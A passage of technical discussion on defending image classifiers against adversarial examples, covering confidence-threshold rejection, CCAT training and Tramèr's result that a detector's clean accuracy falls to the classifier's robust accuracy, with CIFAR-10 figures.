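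A rejection rule can still be useful even if a determined attacker can beat it. Many adversarial examples lie just past the decision boundary, where confidence is low, so a confidence threshold rejects them. The attacker then has to find a confident error, which generally takes a larger change to the image. Stutz and colleagues also needed more steps and restarts to attack models trained with CCAT than models trained with ordinary adversarial training. The extra computation is a weak deterrent, because an attacker can keep trying and may need only one image to succeed. The larger change is a stronger deterrent, because it may be too large to go unnoticed.

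Tramèr's work also supports part of this reply. He proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust at ε, so the option to reject can double the change an attacker needs. Proven results for practical networks closely match this: one CIFAR-10 classifier had a proven robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a separate network that could reject images had 37% at 8/255. But Tramèr's construction gains the extra robustness by rejecting every image, clean or attacked, that is within ε/2 of an image the classifier labels differently. The detector's accuracy on clean images therefore falls to the original classifier's robust accuracy. If that were 39%, the detector would correctly label only 39% of clean images, and a person would have to examine most of the rest.
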